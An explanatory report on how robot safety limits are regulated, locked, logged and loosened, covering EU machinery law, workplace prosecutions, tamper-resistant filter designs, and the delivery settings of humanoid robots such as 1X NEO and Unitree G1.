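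### Foreseeable misuse, corruption and records

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer has to consider such misuse in the risk assessment and design the machine to prevent it where it would create a risk. Two German surveys both linked the defeat of safety devices to setup and fault-finding, so a machine-tool maker can hardly claim that defeat during these tasks was unpredictable.

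The regulation also addresses the motive for tampering. Guards must not be easy to bypass, but they must also obstruct the view as little as possible and let workers do essential tasks, if possible without removing the guards.

The most useful rules for a robot's safety filter are those on protection against corruption. Manufacturers must identify the software and data on which a machine's compliance depends and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional changes. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, legitimate or not. Reducing the safety margin presumably counts as a configuration change, so a robot should record it even when the integrator was entitled to do so.

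The five-year log described earlier covers interventions as well as software versions. If a maker's update reduced a robot's safety margin in June 2028 and the robot injured someone in 2031, the authorities could still find out when the update was installed. Machines whose behaviour evolves by itself must also log data on their safety decisions and keep it for one year. The regulation gives workers and their safety representatives no right to read either log.

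These rules apply from 20 January 2027, a date set by a July 2023 correction. Machines that reached the market earlier under the 2006 directive can remain on sale, so many robots will work for years without the new records.

The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not change that date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, under the amendment, the technical requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, a camera system that recognises people could therefore have to meet the general safety requirements but not the specific ones for AI. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

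### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for it. They must assess the risks, prepare the technical documents, declare that the machine conforms and attach the CE mark. A physical or digital change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

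If a factory replaces a robot's filter with its own software and must wire a new scanner into the safety controls to restore safety, the factory will probably become the manufacturer. An integrator who picks 0.2 m from the maker's range of 0.2 to 0.6 m will not, because the maker foresaw that choice. The shift leader who changes the setting with a borrowed access code is harder to classify. The change increases the risk, but restoring the old number would remove that added risk without an additional guard. Read literally, the rule therefore applies more clearly to a major rebuild than to a single changed number.

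The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who count as the manufacturer if they modify a machine in a way that might affect its compliance. A distributor who cut the margin before delivery could therefore take on duties that a customer who made the same cut afterward would not. Private owners who modify a machine for personal use are exempt, which will matter if people buy robots for their homes.

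A maker plans its own updates, so they can hardly count as substantial modifications. The ban on changing safety settings mentions operators and the machine itself, but not the maker. The maker must still act if it has reason to believe a machine it has sold no longer conforms. However, the maker also carries out the risk assessment that determines whether a margin of 0.4 m is enough.

### Employers, prosecutions and fines

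The regulation requires member states to penalise manufacturers, importers and distributors that break its rules, and lets each state set the amounts. A factory that defeats a guard usually falls under workplace law instead. DGUV notes that in Germany the company using the machine is responsible for operating it safely, but that the manufacturer can also be liable if it failed to allow for foreseeable misuse.

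The United States has no equivalent of the European regulation for industrial machines. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, who must guard machines and keep them from starting during servicing. Its rule on isolating and locking off energy sources also applies during production if a worker has to remove or bypass a guard to service the machine.

A death in Alabama led to a criminal conviction under that rule. In June 2016 Regina Elsea, 20, and three colleagues entered a robot cell at the car-parts maker Ajin USA to clear a sensor fault without locking off the machinery. The machinery moved and fatally injured her. The company pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a federal court fined it $500,000 and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution. A trapped-key system might have saved her, because the machinery cannot restart without a key that workers can carry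 into the cell.

In Britain, HSE prosecuted Merlin, the operator of the Alton Towers amusement park, after a roller-coaster crash in June 2015. The ride's control system had stopped a train because an empty one stood on the track ahead. Engineers mistook the stop for a fault and overrode it, and two passengers each lost a leg in the collision. A court fined Merlin £5 million in 2016. Workers might likewise mistake a necessary stop for a nuisance stop if a faulty planner made their robot stop more often.

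Both penalties came after someone had been hurt, which limits how much they deter. A manager who has defeated a safeguard for years without an accident may think a fine is unlikely.

### Locks and logs for a safety filter

Engineers can build software versions of most of these measures into a robot's safety filter. Each works against some of the four ways of loosening the filter, but not others.

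| Measure | Defeat by the user | Permitted reconfiguration | Update by the maker | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed limits | Blocks altered settings, but not interference with sensors | Blocks values outside the signed range | No effect | Confines it to the signed range |
| Rights split between site and maker | Blocks one person acting alone | Blocks loosening that only the site wants | Blocks it only if the site must also agree | Slows it |
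| Overrides that expire | No effect | Ends temporary changes on time | No effect | Blocks drift from forgotten changes |
| Change log | Exposes altered settings | Records it | Records it | Exposes it if someone compares entries with the original |
| Independent inspection | Finds it at the next visit | Can reject a poor choice | Finds it if the inspector holds the original limit | Finds it at the next visit |

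A signed limit carries a digital signature, a short code that the maker computes from the settings file with a secret key. The robot checks the code with a matching public key before it accepts the file. If anyone changes the margin from 0.6 to 0.2 m, the code no longer matches the file and the robot will not start. The signature has to cover every number that affects the limit, including the braking deceleration. It should also cover the robot's serial number and a version number, so that the robot rejects old files and files from other robots. Whoever holds the secret key, normally the maker, can sign any value.

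Splitting the right to change a robot's safety filter between the maker and the site reduces the maker's power. A site could tighten its filter freely, but any loosening would need approval from both the maker and the site's safety officer. This is one of the few locks that can restrain a maker, because an update with a smaller safety margin would not take effect until the site agreed. However, the maker also writes the software that checks for the site's approval, and a site under production pressure might willingly approve the change.

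The German inspectors often found safeguards still defeated after the task was done, a problem that expiring overrides address. Suppose a robot runs 112.5 hours a week and needs a looser margin for two one-hour repairs. If the override expires after each repair, the robot runs with the looser margin for 1.8% of that time. If nobody restores the margin after a repair on Monday morning, the robot runs with the looser margin for nearly the whole week. Someone could renew the override every hour, but that would take more than 100 renewals a week, which would stand out in the log. An override should not expire mid-movement, because a sudden change of limit could surprise the technician standing beside the arm.

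A log can expose drift, but an alarm may miss it if the software compares each new value only with the previous one. Suppose a site cuts its margin from 0.60 to 0.35 m in five steps of 0.05 m, and the alarm sounds when a change exceeds 15% of the current value. Each cut is between 8% and 12.5%, so the alarm never sounds, although the margin shrinks by 42% in total. If the software compares each value with the one at acceptance, the alarm sounds at the second cut. Each log entry can also contain a code computed from the previous entry, so that deleting an earlier entry leaves a mismatch. However, a log doesn't block changes, and an alarm doesn't help if it goes only to the manager who ordered the cuts.

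Independent inspectors can measure how far from a person the robot actually stops, which the software cannot check. A change made at a random time goes unnoticed for an average of six months if inspectors visit yearly, or six weeks if they visit quarterly. To detect a limit changed by a maker's update, inspectors need a record of the original limit that the maker cannot alter.

European law requires some outside checks, mostly before sale. An independent body must assess a safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That wording may or may not cover a network that stops learning once it leaves the factory. Manufacturers may assess most other machines themselves.

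The remaining gap is therefore that a maker can lower its own default. A rule could require makers to publish each limit as a number, announce any loosening before the update and give their evidence to a regulator. The machinery rules require the robot to identify its software, but an owner cannot learn from a version number that the margin has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 m. The recall rules for American cars go somewhat further. Under them, the road safety regulator demanded an explanation when Tesla altered part of its Autopilot remedy, but only after the change.

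### Repair, rescue and the motive that locks create

Locks can endanger people as well as protect them. If a robot arm has pinned someone against a table, a filter that forbids all movement near a person would also keep the arm from backing away. Interlocked doors pose a similar problem, so the standard provides for three kinds of release. An escape release lets a person inside get out, an emergency release lets rescuers in, and an auxiliary release opens the guard when the lock has failed. The Machinery Regulation requires machines that people enter to have openings large enough for rescue equipment. A robot needs an equivalent, such as a way to release its joints by hand, without a password, when the motors are off.

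Any such release can also be used to defeat the safeguard. A plant can make misuse easy to see without slowing rescue, for example with a release that breaks a seal when used and that an authorised person has to reset before the robot runs again.

Repairs are a more frequent difficulty. Suppose a technician replaces a worn gripper and the robot will not restart until the maker has signed the new settings. The robot in the earlier example made 400 parts an hour at 1 m/s, so a four-hour wait would lose 1,600 parts, while taking 12 minutes to defeat the lock would lose 80. If the maker replied within ten minutes, defeating the lock would save no time. A maker that wants users to leave its locks in place therefore has to staff the approval desk at night, as DJI did for drone pilots. DJI eventually found the growing number of requests a burden.

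A customer who depends on the maker also risks the maker closing, ending support for an old model or being sold, as Veo Robotics was. If the only signing key disappeared, the owner could not even make the filter stricter. Makers could guard against this by depositing a key with an independent body, but each additional key holder could also loosen the limit.

Locks that are too rigid can push people towards cruder workarounds, such as covering a sensor or switching off the whole filter. The 2007 amendment to ISO's standard noted that alternative operating modes can prevent the temptation to defeat a device, and robots with locked settings need such modes as much as lathes do.

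## Humanoid robots: strict or permissive settings at delivery

A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, whereas an industrial arm usually stays where it is because brakes hold its joints. Most safety filters fall back on stopping the robot, but for a humanoid the usual emergency stop may itself hurt someone. Makers already sell humanoids, but the international safety standard for them is still a draft, so for now makers and their customers decide how strict the limits are at delivery.

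### Why a walking robot cannot simply stop

A simple model of walking treats the robot as a single mass at height z, balanced on a weightless leg. While the foot is a distance x ahead of the mass, gravity slows the mass at a rate of (g/z)x, where g is 9.81 m/s². A robot moving at speed v comes to rest above its foot if v² = (g/z)x², so it has to place the foot this far ahead:

x = v√(z/g)

The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, is 1.27 m tall and walks at up to 2 m/s. If its center of mass is 0.7 m above the ground, stopping from full speed in one step would require placing a foot 0.53 m ahead, which is too far for legs 0.6 m long, so the robot would need several steps. From 0.5 m/s, it would need a single step of 0.13 m. A low speed limit therefore helps a humanoid more than a robot arm, because it also lets the humanoid make a controlled stop almost immediately.

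The robot needs power, sensors and working balance software for those steps. If only the planner has failed, a filter can ignore its commands and let the balance software walk the robot to a halt. If the balance software has failed, the robot can only fall. The planner and the balance software are not always separate. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the home robot NEO, reports that NEO's maker built one learned model to control both walking and hand movements.

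If a G1 toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6 m/s. The robot would also cover 1.27 m of floor, more than the 1.09 m protective distance in the earlier example of an arm moving at 1 m/s. A safety zone around a humanoid therefore has to allow for a fall as well as the distance the robot needs to stop.

Makers soften the fall in different ways. According to the *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, the emergency stop puts the G1 into a damping mode, in which the motors resist movement but no longer drive it, and the robot slowly sinks to the ground. MYBOTSHOP advises against switching the robot off while it is standing. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, gives operators of its Walker Tienkung a remote button that stiffens all the joints. This stops the arms and legs from swinging, but a robot that freezes in mid-stride may still topple.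 The last resort is an emergency stop on the robot's back, which someone has to press by walking up to a robot that is out of control.

Stopping Unitree's cheaper R1 takes longer. According to MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree R1 User Manual*, the operator must hold the emergency stop buttons for more than five seconds, enough time for a robot walking at 1 m/s to cover 5 m. The delay may be meant to keep an accidental press from making the robot fall. A nuisance stop is worse when the robot breaks something or has to be lifted afterwards, which gives users another reason to dislike a filter that stops it often.

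The R1 cannot balance while standing up, so an operator has to hold it by a handle behind the shoulder at every start. MYBOTSHOP tells users to keep a safe distance from the robot during operation. A filter that forbade all movement near people would prevent the robot from starting, so it needs a separate starting mode, much as a lathe needs one for setting up.

Wheeled robots avoid most of this because a robot on a wide wheeled base normally stays upright without power. AgiBot's G2 has a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base, and its manual simply tells users to press the emergency stop button on the robot. A buyer who needs a dependable stop more than the ability to climb stairs can choose wheels instead of legs.

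### ISO 25785-1 and the work in China and the United States

The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO listed it in mid-2026 as a committee draft, an early text on which national members comment. In a February 2026 ZDNet Korea report, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of A3, the US automation trade association, put publication at around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard. Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, also describes a three-year timetable.

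Older standards do not fully cover humanoid robots. According to the proposal that led ISO to start the project, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 for service robots does not deal with industrial workplaces. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, similarly found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when standing still.

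ISO 25785-1, which is still unfinished, will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will leave out household robots and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. A G1 in a factory would therefore be covered when its own planner steers it, but not when a worker steers it by remote control. A later Part 2 will cover how integrators build these machines into an application.

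According to the German standards body DIN, work on adopting the text in Europe began in January 2026. The Machinery Regulation will apply about 16 months before the text's planned publication, so humanoid makers will at first have to meet the regulation's general requirements without a standard written for their machines.

China presented its first national system of humanoid standards in early 2026. Safety and ethics is one of the system's six parts, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state media. In August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft includes a unique identifier for each robot, which could help an inspector match a robot to its original settings if the maker kept a record of them. In June the ministry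 had helped launch a programme that aims to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026. China could therefore have thousands of robots at work before most of the standards exist.

The United States depends mainly on the international project and on voluntary work by bodies such as IEEE. In Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a product liability lawyer writes that "no coherent U.S. regulatory framework governs these devices."

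*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. This imbalance is a problem for robots whose limits exist only in software.

### What buyers get with NEO and the G1

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, makes NEO and sells it for use in homes. The G1 is popular with developers and researchers. The two robots differ in almost every way that matters for a safety limit.

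| | 1X NEO | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 kg, 1.68 m | 35 kg, 1.27 m |
| Top speed | Walks at 1.4 m/s, runs at 6.2 m/s; hands reach 8 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Strength | Lifts 70 kg, carries 25 kg | Up to 90 N·m of torque at the knee, 120 N·m in the EDU version; arms hold 2 to 3 kg |
| People nearby | Meant to work among them | Users should keep a safe distance |
| Means of stopping | None in the published specifications | Remote control, after which the robot slowly falls |
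| Who can change its behaviour | 1X through updates; owners can set no-go zones | Users choose a speed mode; developers can program some versions |
| Developer mode | None in the published specifications | Yes |

These speeds and strengths describe what the hardware can do, which may be more than the delivered software permits.

1X's *NEO*, the product page, relies on the body to keep people safe. A soft polymer lattice covers the robot, tendons drive light limbs, and covers over the joints keep fingers out. 1X also gives a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. This measure comes from car crash tests, where US rules allow up to 700 for an average-sized adult. If a blow pushes the head with a steady acceleration a, measured in multiples of gravity, for T seconds, then

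HIC = a^2.5 × T

If a blow changes the head's speed by 2 m/s over 5 milliseconds of contact, the HIC is about 53. Padding that stretches the contact to 10 milliseconds lowers the HIC to about 19. Doubling the change in speed multiplies the HIC by 5.7 if the contact time stays the same. The specification gives no test speed. If 1X measured 250 with the hand at 4 m/s, a blow at the full 8 m/s could reach about 1,400.

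The measure also covers only blows to the head, not how hard NEO might squeeze someone against a worktop. The published specifications include no limit on contact force. The padding would not help if NEO hit someone with a pan it was holding.

1X limits NEO's tasks as well as its physical design. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports an interview in which 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said the robot will not pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. SMARTmania adds that 1X blocks cooking entirely at first. For chores NEO does not know, an owner can schedule a 1X employee to steer it remotely with a virtual reality headset. Owners can also steer it themselves from anywhere, so the person controlling the robot may not be in the room with the people near it.

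1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state that the robot's published specifications are a general illustration and not a warranty. The terms also cap the company's liability at the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows. Separate terms cover the sale itself, and 1X presents them only at purchase.

The G1 relies on people keeping their distance instead. If its calf is about 0.3 m long, a knee torque of 120 N·m can produce about 400 newtons at the foot, two and a half times the 160-newton limit in the earlier forearm example. MYBOTSHOP warns users to keep away from the robot, but this does not limit its force.

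Unitree explains that debug mode, meant for developers, halts the robot's own motion-control program so that it doesn't conflict with the developer's commands. Any limit that exists only in that program would stop working, though the emergency stop still works. Researchers have good reasons to want this access. Yang and colleagues could not have built their safety filter for the G1 if the robot had accepted only Unitree's software. But a buyer who isn't doing research gets the same access, and so a strong machine with whatever limits they choose to write. MYBOTSHOP's manual also prints the default password for one of the robot's computers, so an owner who never changes it leaves that computer open to anyone who can reach the robot's network.

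### Figure, Tesla and Agility

Other makers supply robots mainly to companies, and the customer's site often determines how close people can get. BMW used Figure AI's Figure 02 for ten months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, and BMW mentions additional safety barriers and partitions. A strict filter matters less behind a barrier because hardly anyone is within the robot's reach.

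Figure 03, the next model, has foam-padded limbs and sensitive fingertips, and Figure began testing it in homes in late 2025, according to Mondaq. Padding helps with light contact, but it does not determine how fast the arm may move or who can raise that limit.

Mondaq also reports that Tesla said its Optimus programme was "primarily" for learning and data collection, with plans to place robots outside its own factories by late 2026. Tesla can therefore change Optimus's settings without a customer noticing, and there is little basis yet for predicting which settings a buyer would receive. According to The Robot Report, the logistics firm GXO has used Digit, a robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, and Amazon has tested it. Business customers like these can negotiate over limits in a way that households cannot.

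### Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California after it dismissed him in September 2025. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep into a steel refrigerator door.

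Gruendel's allegation about the safety plan is the most relevant to default settings. He says Figure asked him for a safety roadmap to show two prospective investors, and that he warned executives not to weaken it afterwards. He alleges that the company "gutted" the plan the same month it closed a large investment round, and that managers treated his warnings as obstacles. He is seeking damages and a jury trial.

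Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by late 2026. Both sides have a strong interest in their own version of events. Even if the gash happened as described, it would show that one robot could hit hard during a fault, not what limits Figure sets for customers. The test records and successive versions of the safety plan would be much better evidence, and a trial might make them public.

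### Incidents involving people

Well-documented injuries from humanoids are hard to find, and the available accounts mostly describe malfunctions and near misses. According to SMARTmania, NEO almost fell while closing a dishwasher in an early Wall Street Journal test, and a person was steering it remotely the whole time. Fortune (2026) also reports that NEO sometimes falls over. The refrigerator incident is Gruendel's allegation, and it involved no injury.

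Humanoids' operating record is too short to show that they are safe. Even if nobody was hurt during the 1,250 hours of the BMW pilot, the injury rate could still be as high as one every 417 hours by the rule of three. Barriers also kept people away from the robot for at least part of that time, so the pilot provides little evidence of how it behaves near people.

A remote operator makes it even harder to learn from a clean safety record. If a person steers the robot through difficult chores, a year without an accident partly reflects that person's judgement. A maker that withdrew its operators and kept the same limits would be relying on a record that the robot's planner had not achieved on its own.

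### Pressure towards strict limits

The strongest pressure for strict limits comes from customers who can refuse to buy. Franklin told her Korean audience that standards are not law, but that companies have to follow them once customers or regulators ask for certification. She advised humanoid makers to plan their safety design and certification from the start of development. A carmaker or logistics firm can insist on certification because it buys many robots and is responsible for its workers' safety.

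Courts can also make a permissive setting expensive. The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) cites a Miami jury's August 2025 verdict of $329 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that expressly extend strict liability, which does not depend on fault, to software. Investors in robotics firms now routinely examine insurance cover, past incidents and safety documents, and insurers have reason to do the same before pricing a policy.

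Liability may lead makers to add warnings instead of limits, though. A lawyer writing on Mondaq considers failure to warn perhaps the easiest claim to bring against the maker of a home robot. A maker can reduce that risk with a longer manual and a message in the app, without slowing the robot. DJI likewise replaced its no-fly blocks with warnings.

Gruendel's allegation also points to a weakness in investors' checks. A strict safety plan shown before an investment does not protect anyone if the company can cut it afterwards. Investors would need to examine the settings on delivered robots as well as the plan.

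### Pressure towards permissive limits

Current humanoids are slow and unreliable at housework, which gives makers a reason to avoid anything that slows the robots further. In one of NEO's first press tests, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one garment, SMARTmania reports. Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026. Safety filters on robot arms have sometimes improved success rates and sometimes cut them sharply, and a sharp drop would be hard to accept for a maker whose robots complete only 56% of trials.

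Competition adds to this pressure. China had more than 400 humanoid models by July 2026, according to Xinhua. Unitree sells the R1 for $4,900, about a quarter of NEO's $20,000 price. Figure has forecast more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029. Gruendel's lawyer, Robert Ottinger, speaking for his client, described Figure's approach as a "rush to market".

Fast, fluent movement impresses audiences at demonstrations, but they may not learn how a company achieved it. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely controlled some of what the Optimus robots did, and Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. A robot that pauses whenever a guest walks past would look worse than one controlled by a skilled operator, although it might be the safer product.

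Børnich has publicly defended a similar trade. He presents privacy in the home as a sliding scale, where NEO works better the more data an owner shares. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he told the Wall Street Journal. His argument concerns cameras, not speed or force, but a maker could likewise offer better performance in exchange for looser motion limits, and many owners would probably accept.

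### Different answers for factories, homes and laboratories

Humanoid robots will probably arrive in factories with strict protection, but much of it will be barriers around a fairly fast robot. Barriers suit customers like BMW and are easier to check than software. They also remove part of the humanoid's appeal, which according to IEEE is its promise to work in places designed for people. Once a factory wants to remove the barriers, the safety filter will have to protect people instead. The robot will then work more slowly, and the factory will compare its output with what the plant already produces.

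Falls are another problem behind the barrier. UBTECH forbids one person from moving the Walker Tienkung by hand and requires a special transfer device. If recovering a fallen robot took 15 minutes, each fall would lose 18 parts at the BMW pilot's average rate, and one fall per shift would take up about 3% of a 7.5-hour day. That would give workers a reason to enter the cell early and engineers a reason to loosen any safety filter whose stops ended in falls.

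Home robots will probably start out strict about tasks and become looser through updates. NEO's ban on cooking is an example, since 1X describes a robot that gains abilities with each update (Oitzman, 2025, *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*). Some of this loosening will be justified, because a robot that has learned to handle a hot pan safely should be allowed to use one. But as with Tesla's driver monitoring, the maker would decide when the evidence of safety was good enough. A serious injury or a large verdict could quickly reverse the trend.

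Research robots come with permissive settings, which their buyers want because a laboratory cannot test a new walking controller on a robot that rejects outside commands. These settings are fairly safe when trained people hang the robot from a frame, as MYBOTSHOP recommends, and stand clear. The danger grows when someone uses the same model outside the laboratory. Mondaq describes the R1 as suitable for homes, but MYBOTSHOP warns that robots are dangerous when untrained people use them. A family that bought an R1 for its low price would need an adult to hold it up every time it started.
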